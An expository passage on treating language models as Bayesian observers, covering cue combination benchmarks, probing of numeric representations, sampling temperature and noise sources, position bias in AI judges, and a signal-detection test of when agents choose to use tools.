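Errors of perception could not occur in the urn problems. But a language model judging where a mark lies on a line in a picture can misread the picture, so it may judge better if it also uses what it saw on earlier trials or a sentence describing the same line. Researchers have tested whether models use this extra information as a Bayesian observer would, and have searched the networks' internal activity for something that corresponds to the observer's noisy measurement.

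### BayesBench

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested nine models on BayesBench, a set of four estimation tasks. The tasks are to estimate the position of a marker on a line as a number from 0 to 1, the ratio of a shorter line to a longer one, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path (the "maze"), and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. In the first three, the model receives a picture, a text version or both. The text versions show the lines in typed characters and describe the path in words.

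Each task has three sessions with different but overlapping ranges, so the same marker position can be high in one session's range and low in another's. The prompt includes earlier trials and the model's own answers to them. Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of line ratios drifted towards the middle of the range, as people's estimates do. Many models also moved their answers towards a range stated in the prompt, and a deliberately wrong range increased their errors.

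Ma, Wang and Fountas chose these tasks because the correct answer is the stimulus value, which makes any bias easy to see, and because they can control the noise, unlike in everyday images. They treat the models as black boxes and infer each model's strategy from its answers, as psychologists do with people.

BayesBench uses estimates rather than choices, so it yields no choice curve and therefore no criterion or point of subjective equality. But an estimate can reveal a pull towards the prior mean that a left-or-right answer would hide.

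### Three models of the answers

The simplest model fitted to the answers is the linear observer. Its average estimate for a stimulus x is wx + b, with random response noise added. The static Bayesian observer instead uses the shrinkage formula from earlier, with a fixed prior mean m:

estimate = (1 - p)x + pm

Here p is the weight on the prior. Suppose p is 0.2 and a session's markers lie between 0.2 and 0.6, so m is 0.4. The average estimate for a marker at 0.6 is then 0.56. In a session centred on 0.6, the average estimate for the same marker would be 0.60.

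The third model, the sequential observer, is a Kalman filter that uses its last estimate as the prior mean for the next trial, so its estimates depend on the order of the trials. If the last estimate was 0.3 and the gain is 0.8, the estimate for a marker at 0.6 is 0.54.

Within one session, the first two models are hard to tell apart because any straight line with a slope between 0 and 1 can be rewritten as a static Bayesian observer with a suitable prior mean. A habit of giving cautious, middling answers would fit the data as well as Bayesian inference would. Ma, Wang and Fountas acknowledge that the linear model covers many such habits, and they do not treat a good fit in one condition as proof of Bayesian behaviour.

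The equations also leave out a constraint that could have made the test stricter. In the Bayesian observer of the earlier sections, noise enters before the prior does, so the same noise determines both the pull towards the middle and the scatter of the answers. In BayesBench, the noise enters after the averaging, and its size is a free parameter. If we approximate the example's range of 0.2 to 0.6 with a bell curve of the same standard deviation, 0.115, a prior weight of 0.2 is optimal only when the measurement noise is 0.058, and answers to the same marker should then scatter by about 0.046. A model whose answers scattered by only 0.01 would be giving the prior far too much weight, but the static Bayesian observer could still fit it perfectly.

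### Text and image together

Ma, Wang and Fountas study how the models combine text and images by comparing the models' answers when given both with three mixtures of their answers when given each alone. One mixture weights text and image equally, another uses the best-fitting weight, and the third uses weights based on reliability.

They calculate the reliability weights in two ways. The first uses only the variance of the model's answers to each source, without the true values. This can mislead, because a model that gives nearly the same answer to every picture has low variance and so looks reliable. The second uses the true values to correct each source's answers for bias, then accounts for the size of the remaining errors and the correlation between them.

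High accuracy can hide poor weighting, as GPT-5 Mini's results on the maze task show. Its error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with the image, on a scale where always answering with the middle of the range scores 1. If the two errors are independent, the image should get a weight of only 0.25%. A weight of 10% would raise the error from 0.01 to 0.022. With both sources, GPT-5 Mini was less accurate than the reliability-weighted mixture, and Ma, Wang and Fountas conclude that the model did not reduce the image's influence enough.

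Poor weighting is one possible explanation, but GPT-5 Mini may instead have calculated the distance from the text on most trials and relied on the picture on others. It was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could not switch off, and they attribute its near-perfect text score to this remaining reasoning. The average error does not distinguish switching between text and picture from giving the picture a constant weight.

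Llama-4 Maverick did better with both sources than the reliability-weighted mixture. This doesn't show that it beat Bayes' rule, because the mixture is only the best *linear* combination of two separate answers and can't use information those answers leave out. A model that sees both inputs could, for example, use the picture to locate the marker roughly and the typed characters to find its exact position. Ma, Wang and Fountas found that a random forest, a flexible statistical method, predicted Llama's combined answers from its separate ones better than a linear formula did. They take this as a sign of nonlinear combination, although such a flexible method can fit many patterns more closely than a straight line, whatever their cause.

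### Scoring the direction of change

The most original part of BayesBench is its Bayesian Consistency Score, which measures how the fitted prior weight p changes when conditions change. Five changes should each make a Bayesian observer rely more on the prior:

- a prompt that says the data are noisy and tells the model to behave like a Bayesian observer
- a prompt that states the range of ten earlier observations
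- a constant blur on the images
- a blur that increases over the session
- a longer record of earlier trials

A model gains a point if p rises or stays the same and loses one if p falls. It gets zero if p exceeds 0.9, because the model is then almost ignoring the stimulus. The maximum is 5 points per task.

| Model | Line ratio | Marker | Maze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
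| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | -2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | -0.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | -1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Ma, Wang and Fountas count only the direction of the change because the right size depends on how well a model perceives the stimulus. An accurate model, for example, may need to adjust very little when an image is blurred. They also wanted a measure that distinguishes between models even when all of them are accurate.

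This solution has drawbacks. A rise in p from 0.100 to 0.101 scores as much as a rise to 0.4, although only the second might be large enough to match the added noise. A model that did not respond to any of the five changes would get full marks. Accurate models also have an advantage, because p cannot fall below zero. If a model starts with no weight on the prior, it can only stay the same or move in the rewarded direction. This may partly explain why more accurate models tended to score higher, and why GPT-5 Mini has the highest total despite its trouble with the maze.

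The first condition on the list measures whether a model follows an instruction, so it is weak evidence of what the model does unprompted. The blur conditions are better evidence but not decisive, because an observer who guesses the middle of the range whenever the marker is illegible will also produce a flatter line as the blur increases, without weighing anything by its reliability.

### Newer tests with both sources degraded

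BayesBench blurred only the images. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) also degraded the text, in a similar marker task with six vision-language models (language models that also accept images). The picture shows the marker as a blob on a ruled line, at six levels of noise. A sentence gives the position either exactly or as an interval up to 0.5 wide. On conflict trials, the picture and the sentence disagree by 0.05 or 0.10, so the answer shows how much weight the model gave to each.

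Xie and Alanwar estimated each source's reliability from the model's errors with that source alone and calculated the ideal weight on the image for all 36 combinations. In every model, the actual weight rose with the ideal weight, but by too little. The slope of actual against ideal weight was 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B, 0.69 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and between 0.11 and 0.43 for the other four. With a slope of 0.43, a model raises the image's weight by only 0.17 when the ideal increase is 0.40.

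The individual answers look less like a weighted average, since between 39% and 78% of them were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. A measured image weight of 0.3 can therefore mean that the model gave the text's midpoint on most trials and relied on the image on the rest. The copied midpoints are direct evidence of such switching, which Ernst and Banks could rule out in people.

A second experiment by Xie and Alanwar tested a prior that models acquire in training. They recoloured objects in photographs, for example making a banana purple, and asked for the colour of "the banana" or "the object". Naming the object reduced the probability of reporting the visible colour by 4 to 9 percentage points when the image was clear. In five of the six models, this effect grew in relative terms as the researchers drained colour from the image, as expected if a model relies more on its prior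 when the evidence is weak. Xie and Alanwar also tried to predict each model's answers with Bayes' rule, but the prediction failed a calibration check, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, come closest to measuring choice curves. They gave four models 2,765 questions, each with a picture and a passage that support different answers, such as a picture of a blue sky and a passage describing a grey one. They blurred the picture at six levels, replaced anywhere from none to all of the passage's words with random ones, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two answers. On average, the probability of the text's answer followed an S-shaped curve, rising as the picture became more blurred and falling as more words were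 replaced. The horizontal axis shows the quality of the evidence rather than a physical stimulus such as tilt, and the probabilities come directly from the model's output rather than from repeated choices.

Their model of these choices is the familiar sum of log odds, with an adjustable weight for each source:

log odds of the text's answer = β_T × text evidence + β_V × image evidence + prior log odds

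To measure the prior and the evidence from each source, the researchers asked each question with no evidence, with only the passage, and with only the picture. The log odds without evidence are the prior, and subtracting them from the log odds with one source gives the evidence from that source. Under Bayes' rule with independent sources, the weights on the passage evidence and the picture evidence are both 1.

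Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on conditions in which at most one source was degraded and predicted the answers to new questions in which both were degraded. The formula explained 80 to 86% of the variance in the log odds for three models and 69% for Gemma3. With both weights fixed at 1, it explained 14 to 32 percentage points less. A rule that follows whichever source is more decisive did even worse. The fitted weights also worked, without refitting, for pictures with blacked-out pixels and for fluent passages that gave weaker support for their answer.

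The formula separates the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it. Suppose the passage alone gives log odds of 4 for its answer, the picture alone gives -2, and the prior is neutral. With a weight of 1 on each, the total is 2 and the text's answer has a probability of 88%. With a weight of 0.6 on the text and 1 on the image, the total is 0.4 and the probability is 60%, so the model still favours the text's answer although it gives the picture more weight. Barua and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3.5 on two of the three sets of questions. Earlier reports that such models have "blind faith in text" may therefore partly reflect that a passage states its answer, while a picture needs interpreting.

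This smooth addition of evidence can be consistent with the copying that Xie and Alanwar observed, because the experiments measured different things. A model's internal preference for one of two answers can change gradually even if the model, when asked for a number, repeats the one in the text. Barua and colleagues checked their measure by letting the models reason and choose, and the choice agreed with the measured preference 75 to 82% of the time. They did not vary the prior separately from the evidence, so the prior's weight of 1 remains largely untested. A version of the formula that left this weight free gave a value close to 1 for three models but only 0.53 to 0.66 for Qwen3.5.

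### Weber's law inside a network

All these experiments infer a measurement from answers, but in a language model researchers can also look for it directly. The network processes a prompt in layers, each of which represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. Cacioli (2026) asked in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* whether these lists are arranged as Weber's law would suggest.

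Cacioli tested whether Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B represent numbers on a linear scale, where 100 and 200 are ten times as far apart as 10 and 20, or on a logarithmic scale, where the two distances are equal. Cacioli measured the distances between each model's representations of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, and did the same for durations and lengths. The logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear one in all 96 combinations of model, kind of quantity and layer. For durations, a less compressed power function sometimes fitted best. Cacioli also notes that other smooth, compressed scales would give similar results.

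A possible cause is the training text, in which small numbers are much more common than large ones. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a whole number n fell roughly as n^-0.77. A system that devotes more of its capacity to common values, as in Wei and Stocker's theory of perception, would spread out the small numbers and compress the large ones. Cacioli did not alter the training text, so this explanation rests on a correlation.

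The models' choices differed more than their representations did. Cacioli asked the models which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger. Llama's estimated Weber fraction, the relative difference needed for reliable discrimination, was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's was 0.53, and its choices depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers than on their ratio. Cacioli later added a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which had a fraction of 0.18 with an interval from 0.04 to 1.53.

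Even Llama's result does not look like noisy measurement. An observer with constant noise on a logarithmic scale who is 75% correct at a 20% difference should score 57% when the larger number exceeds the smaller by 5%, and almost 100% when it is three times as large. Llama scored 75% and 89%. Lapses could explain the 11% of errors on the easier pairs, but they would also lower the score on the close pairs. Cacioli adjusted the Weber fraction to correct for a preference for one answer position, which may account for part of the mismatch. Llama may also misread certain expressions whatever the ratio.

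Llama and Mistral performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, although their representations were again logarithmic. The chance performance is hard to interpret because the questions mixed units, and comparing 1 year with 200 days, for example, requires converting one of them first. Both models represented equal quantities in different units less similarly than different quantities in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not do so.

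### Which layers the comparison uses

To test whether the models use these representations, Cacioli searched each layer for a direction along which the number's logarithm increases, then shifted the model's activity along it. If the model uses this direction to judge a number's size, the shift should change its choice.

At layer 5 of Llama's 32 layers, the shift changed the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic arrangement was clearest, the shift had hardly more effect than a random one. (Cacioli gives this effect as 0.1 points in one place and 1.1 in another, but the conclusion is the same.) In Mistral, the shift also had a larger effect at the earlier layer, but its advantage over random shifts was similar at both layers.

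The direction is uncertain because each representation has 4,096 dimensions and there were only 26 numbers, so many directions fit the numbers perfectly. The later layers might also use magnitude in a way that a shift along one straight line cannot reveal.

A simpler explanation is that the model has already finished the comparison by then. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traces how Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, completes sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". At layer 13, the numbers lie along a curve, but a single direction carries their size. In layer 14, the network copies the first number to the position of the second and adds it along a different direction. Units in layer 14 then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and units in layer 15 combine these partial results into one signal showing which number is larger.

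Hindupur and colleagues tested this account by transplanting activity from one prompt to another. When they moved activity from the prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The transplant had carried over the information that the first number was larger, but not the number 60 itself.

The signal in layer 15 plays the same role as the difference between two measurements in Thurstone's law. A researcher who looked only for the layer with the neatest arrangement of numbers might have picked a different one and mistaken a representation the model doesn't use for the measurement behind its choice. So before treating internal activity as the observer's x, a researcher has to show that changing it changes the answer. The activity must also vary in the right way, because the model's errors may come from later steps.

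### When the answer ignores what the network represents

A network can represent which of two numbers is larger and still give the wrong answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven small open models answered correctly on 50 to 70% of trials, but a probe, a simple classifier trained on their internal activity, identified the larger number on 93 to 99%. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, regardless of the values. A Bayesian model fitted to their choices would attribute this bias to an extreme prior or very noisy perception, and neither would describe what the networks represent.

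The comparison slightly favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples and the models saw only one. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the models on the same task, their average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. Adding the probe's errors to the training objective raised it to 95%. Probes of the first three layers were much less accurate than those of later layers, but their accuracy was a good predictor of which models would answer well. This agrees with Cacioli's evidence that early layers matter.

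Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used signal detection theory to measure the same gap. Six open models classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers often ranked them in reverse, which gives a negative d'. In the running example, a participant who perceives the lines normally but swaps the two keys has a hit rate of 16% and a false-alarm rate of 84%, so d' is -2. Shifting the criterion cannot make d' negative, because it moves both rates in the same direction.

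Laubrock also compared each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training lowered the d' of the answers by 0.34 on average. In another task, judging whether statements with and without negation are true, post-training instead fixed several models' poor answers, although probes had already recovered from every model whether the statements were true.

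Post-training also changed how the models used a stated prior. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 50% to 80% should add 1.39 to the log odds of answering "AI", whatever the text. Before post-training, the models shifted their log odds too little when the stated prior changed, and afterwards most of them shifted too much.

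## What makes a language model's choices vary

In the Bayesian observer, all the randomness lies in the measurement. The participant perceives the line's tilt with some noise, then applies a fixed rule to choose an answer. In a language model, most of the randomness comes from picking the next token. Given the same prompt, the model reads the same tokens and calculates almost the same scores for the possible next tokens each time. The software then uses these scores to pick one at random. A researcher can fit a choice curve to either set of answers, but the steepness of the two curves may have different causes.

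### Five sources of variation

| Source | What changes from one answer to the next | Does it remain at temperature 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The random draw from the possible next tokens | No |
| Wording and order | The phrasing of the question or the order of the options | Yes |
| Degraded input | The noise in a picture or the random words in a passage | Yes |
| Reasoning errors | A wrong step in the written reasoning | Yes, but the same error tends to recur |
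| Server | The rounding of numbers during the calculation | Yes |

Degraded input is the closest counterpart of a noisy measurement, because it changes the evidence before the model processes it. The comparison holds only if the experimenter creates new noise for every trial, since a model that receives the same noisy picture twice has the same "measurement" both times.

The last row is the least obvious, because at temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. But computers round intermediate results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026),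 which draws on work by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users still get different results because they can't control which batch their request joins.

These last-digit differences can change the answer when the two top scores are nearly equal, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that their effect on token probabilities was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. An S-shaped curve implies this pattern. If rounding changes the difference between two scores by a small amount ε, the probability p changes by about p(1 - p)ε, which is 0.25ε at 50% but only 0.01ε at 99%. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some server software has begun to adopt routines whose results do not depend on the batch.

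*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared the size of several of these effects. Four language models judged which of two AI-written summaries of a science article from The Guardian was better. The temperature was 0 wherever the model allowed it. When sent an identical prompt again, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 2 to 4% of their verdicts, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b changed 11 to 15%. The interface to GPT-5-mini has no temperature setting, and GPT-OSS-120b samples tokens while it reasons. A small change to the instructions altered 10 to 24% of verdicts. Swapping the order of the two summaries had the largest effect, reversing the preference on 24 to 53% of pairs.

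### Temperature and the choice curve

If token i has score z_i, a model running at temperature T picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

where the sum covers every possible next token. Suppose that only "A" and "B" are possible, and let Δ = z_A - z_B. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_A/T) gives

P("A") = 1/(1 + exp(-Δ/T))

The odds of answering "A" are therefore exp(Δ/T). If Δ equals the posterior log odds, these are the posterior odds raised to the power 1/T. At T = 1, the model answers "A" with probability equal to its posterior for "A", which is posterior sampling. As T approaches 0, it always gives the more probable answer, which is maximising. A posterior of 80% gives odds of 4 at T = 1, 16 at T = 0.5 and 2 at T = 2.

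| Posterior for A | "A" at T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 98% | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 94% | 80% | 67% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 95% | 81% |

Δ, the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, may not equal the posterior log odds. If it is twice the log odds, the model will sample from the correct posterior at T = 2 and look overconfident at T = 1. Answer frequencies depend only on the ratio Δ/T, so frequencies at one temperature cannot show whether the model is overconfident or has correct scores but is running at a low temperature.

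Temperature alone changes the slope of the curve and leaves its 50% point in place. Suppose a prompt states the measured tilt x from the running example and says that 80% of lines lean right. The correct log odds are 2x + 1.39, so a model with these scores answers "A" with probability

P("A") = 1/(1 + exp(-(2x + 1.39)/T))

The curve crosses 50% at x = -0.69 at any temperature T, and its slope there is 1/(2T). Doubling a Bayesian observer's measurement noise from 1 to 2 also flattens the curve, but it moves the criterion from -0.69 to -2.77. Raising the temperature therefore can't replace degrading the evidence in a test of whether a model weighs its prior as Bayes' rule requires. With equal priors, the effects of temperature and noise are hard to tell apart. A temperature of 1.25 gives almost the same curve as perceptual noise of 1, with 83% "A" answers at x = +1 instead of 84%.

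The formula also assumes that each answer is a single token. Suppose a model can write "A" with either of two tokens, each with a probability of 30%, and "B" with only one, which has a probability of 40%. At T = 1 it answers "A" 60% of the time. At T = 0.5 the share falls to 53%, and at T = 0.2 to 32%. At T = 0 the model always answers "B", because the token for "B" is the most probable. Here temperature does move the 50% point. It can also do so when many different chains of reasoning lead to one answer.

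### Smooth curves at temperature 0

At temperature 0, ignoring any variation from the server, the formula becomes a step function. The model always answers "A" to a given question if Δ is positive and never does if Δ is negative. Researchers still get smooth curves at this setting because they average over different questions.

Suppose a researcher describes each tilt in 100 different ways, and that each description has its own crossing point, the tilt at which the model switches from "B" to "A". Let these crossing points follow a bell curve with mean k and standard deviation ω. At tilt s, the model answers "A" to every description whose crossing point lies below s, so the share of "A" answers is

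P("A") = Φ((s - k)/ω)

This has the same form as the choice curve of a noisy observer, with ω in place of σ. With k = 0 and ω = 1, the two are identical. But ω measures how much the descriptions differ, not the noise in any single judgement. If the researcher asks every question twice, the model repeats all its answers, whereas a person with perceptual noise of 1 would repeat their answer to a tilt of +1 only 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²).

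When judgements are noisy and questions also differ, the width of the curve is √(σ² + ω²), and the two parts can be separated by repeating the questions but not from a single curve. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between repeated answers to one question "prediction noise" and the variation due to the choice of questions "data noise", and adds them using the law of total variance. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Its average score is 70%, and the variance of a single answer is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Of this, 0.17 is prediction noise and 0.04 is data noise.

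How much each source contributes to the variation depends on the task. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between questions account for about 80% of the variance in the estimated average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while wording accounts for 2.7%. On a safety benchmark where AI judges rate the answers, the choice of judge accounts for the largest share, 44%. Asking the same MMLU question three times added so little information that the estimate was 1.6 to 2.4 times less accurate than when the same budget went to more questions and wordings. Messing also points out that temperature 0 hides uncertainty, because a model returns "A" whether it gives that answer a probability of 51% or 99%.

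### A signal-detection study of temperature

In experiments on people, a change in rewards moves the criterion and leaves sensitivity (d') unchanged. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether changing the temperature does the same to a language model. Three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials.

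The "signal" in this study is a correct answer, and the evidence is the average log probability of the tokens in the model's answer. Sensitivity is therefore the degree to which the model gives more probability to its right answers than to its wrong ones. One measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher average log probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

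| Model (trivia questions) | Area at T = 0.1 | Area at T = 2.0 | Criterion at T = 0.1 | Criterion at T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.81 | -2.85 | -2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.76 | -2.88 | -2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B before instruction training | 0.75 | 0.86 | -2.51 | -1.43 |

Temperature changed both quantities in every model, and the same pattern appeared with a second set of questions. High temperatures did not make the models more knowledgeable, and the third model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%.

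These results do not contradict the two-token formula, because the experiment measured something else. With two tokens, temperature affects only the draw, not the question or the scores. If the log odds are 2 for cue A and -2 for cue B, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the d' of the answers from 2.4 to 1.2 and leaves the criterion at zero. In Cacioli's study, temperature also changes which answer the model writes, and the signal-detection analysis then classifies that answer as right or wrong.

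Sensitivity can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to the right answer on one question and 90% to a wrong answer on another, and that all its remaining answers are wrong. Near temperature 0, it produces only the most probable answer to each question. These two answers have the same probability, so probability does not distinguish the right one from the wrong one, and the area under the ROC curve is 0.50. At T = 1, the model also produces some improbable answers, all of them wrong. They lower its accuracy from 50% to 45%, but their low probability distinguishes them from the right answer, so the area rises to 0.59.

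The evidence variable is also flawed, because it rises with fluent wording as well as with correctness. Cacioli found that the official correct answers were usually less probable than the model's own mistakes, though much more probable than randomly chosen wrong answers. The automatic scoring missed about 30% of correct answers. Cacioli argues that this affects all temperatures equally, but that may not hold if temperature changes how the models phrase their answers.

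At T = 1, the two Llama models had almost the same sensitivity, but their criteria differed by 0.48. This suggests that instruction training mainly changed how readily the model gives probable-looking answers, although the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

### A preference for one option as a prior

Many multiple-choice tests label the options A, B, C and D, and models tend to favour some labels whatever the options contain. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) traced this bias mainly to the label tokens themselves and only partly to position. Their method, PriDe, treats the probability of a label as the product of a prior for the label and a probability for the content behind it, and estimates the prior without the correct answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) objected that such work measured only the first token's probability.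 It compared these probabilities with the answers that instruction-trained models write out, and concluded that the models are more robust than the earlier studies implied.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use this form for AI judges that compare two responses. They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 models, with every pair in both orders. For each judge,

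log odds of preferring response 1 = quality difference ± b

with a plus sign when response 1 comes first and a minus sign when it comes second. The position effect b takes the same place in the equation as the prior log odds in the Bayesian observer. Half the sum of the log odds in the two orders gives the quality difference, and half their difference gives b.

Many researchers average the judge's preference probabilities across the two presentation orders, which does not remove the position bias. Suppose the quality difference is 1 and the position bias, b, is 3, both in log odds. The log odds of preferring response 1 are then 1 + 3 = 4 in one order and 1 − 3 = −2 in the other, which correspond to probabilities of 98% and 12%. These average 55%, but a judge without position bias would prefer response 1 with a probability of 73%.

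At temperature 0, this formula predicts that swapping the order reverses a judge's preference whenever b is larger than the quality difference. The bias should then matter most for pairs of similar quality, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this pattern. The pattern alone does not show that the bias is a Bayesian prior, because a fixed habit would have the same effect.

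Other evidence suggests that the bias depends on the layout of the prompt, not on a belief about which position usually holds the better response. Zarei and colleagues placed the article either before or after the two summaries. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 leaned towards the second summary when the article came last. When the article came first, its order-dependent verdicts went to the first summary 52 times as often as to the second. A judge that had learned that first answers tend to be better would favour the first summary in both layouts. When the article came last, GPT-OSS-120b's order-dependent verdicts were split almost evenly between the two positions. A constant b cannot explain this, though the judge's variation between identical calls may explain part of it.

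The researchers reduced the disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65% by letting the judges answer "equal" and having them write reflections before judging each criterion separately. But only 9 to 29% of judgments then produced the same winner in both orders. The order of the grades also affects judges that score a single response against a list of grades. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that some models favour the first grade and others the last, and that averaging over a few random orders reduces the error for most of them.

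Position bias is unusually easy to measure because the experimenter can swap two responses without changing them. Length is harder to isolate, since making a response longer or shorter changes its content. If a judge prefers long responses, the experimenter cannot tell from comparisons alone whether length itself causes the preference or the long responses are better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correction for such a preference comes from the analyst's assumptions rather than from the data.

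### Measuring when a model acts

An AI agent has to decide whether to act before it decides how. When2Call tests whether a model calls a software tool when it should and only then. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have nearly the same balanced accuracy on it, 65% and 64% (the average of a model's accuracy on cases where it should act and on cases where it should not). But Gemma rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi calls it in most cases, including many where it should not. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called FLIPACT that separates these two kinds of failure.

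Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. A number v describes the state, with 0 as the goal, and the tool changes v by a fixed amount m. The evidence for acting is the improvement:

evidence score = |v| - |v + m|

The correct answer is "Yes" if the score is above zero. For example, a humidifier adds two steps of moisture and an industrial dehumidifier removes three. In a very dry room (v = -2), the humidifier scores 2 and the dehumidifier -3. In a dangerously wet room (v = 3), they score -2 and 3. A model must therefore consider the room as well as what each tool does. Two language models estimated the properties of the tools, and a fixed rule determined every correct answer. The main set has 1,880 questions, with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers for each situation.

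The researchers then fitted a logistic choice curve to each model's answers:

P("Yes") = 1/(1 + exp(-a(score - τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ is the score at which the curve crosses 50%. A positive τ means the model acts less often than the rule prescribes. The models answered each question once, nearly always at a temperature of 0.7. When nine of them answered again with a different random seed, 93 to 100% of the answers were the same. The slope therefore mostly reflects differences between questions, as it would at temperature 0.

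Across 44 open models, *a* generally rose with model size within a family. In Qwen3, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. In a panel of 18 models, *a* also correlated with d' on three of four existing tests of when to act (0.67 to 0.70). The criterion, τ, had no such relationship with size across all the models. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had τ values of +2.18 and -1.10. Of the 21 models with reasoning switched off and a well-measured τ, 18 were too reluctant to act.

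The logistic curve is a rough description of what these 21 models do.

| Evidence score | -3 | -2 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Median share of "Yes" | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The share of "Yes" answers jumps between -1 and 0 and is nearly flat on either side. The models respond to whether a tool pushes in the right direction, but hardly at all to how much it helps. They also accept tools that overshoot the goal by as much as the original error, such as an ice bath for someone slightly hot. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "Yes" never reaches 50%, so τ is a point where the fitted curve crosses 50% even though the data never do. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign and rank order of τ.

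Signal detection theory gives a simpler summary. If we take 47% as the hit rate for helpful actions and 15% as the false-alarm rate for harmful ones, sensitivity (d') is 0.96 and the criterion (c) is 0.56, which indicates a reluctance to act. Balanced accuracy is 66%. An observer with the same d' and a neutral criterion would reach 68%, so correcting the reluctance alone could add only about two points.

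A model might also answer "No" often because it prefers the word. The researchers tested this by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" means acting. Reluctance to act keeps τ positive under both wordings, while a preference for "No" raises τ under the original wording and lowers it under the reversed one. Half the sum of the two τ values therefore gives the threshold on the evidence, and half their difference gives the preference for "No", just as the same calculation separates quality from position. Qwen3.5-27B had a τ of +3.07 with the original wording, of which 3.24 was a preference for "No" and -0.17 was the threshold. Four of the 16 models tested followed this pattern, and the other 12 remained reluctant after the correction.

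Even this reluctance may not be an error. The questions don't specify how bad each kind of mistake would be, and an observer who considers a harmful action worse than a missed opportunity should require more evidence before acting. FLIPACT doesn't vary the stakes or the share of cases that call for action, so it can't show whether a model's criterion comes from a prior, a payoff or habit.

### Moving sensitivity and criterion separately

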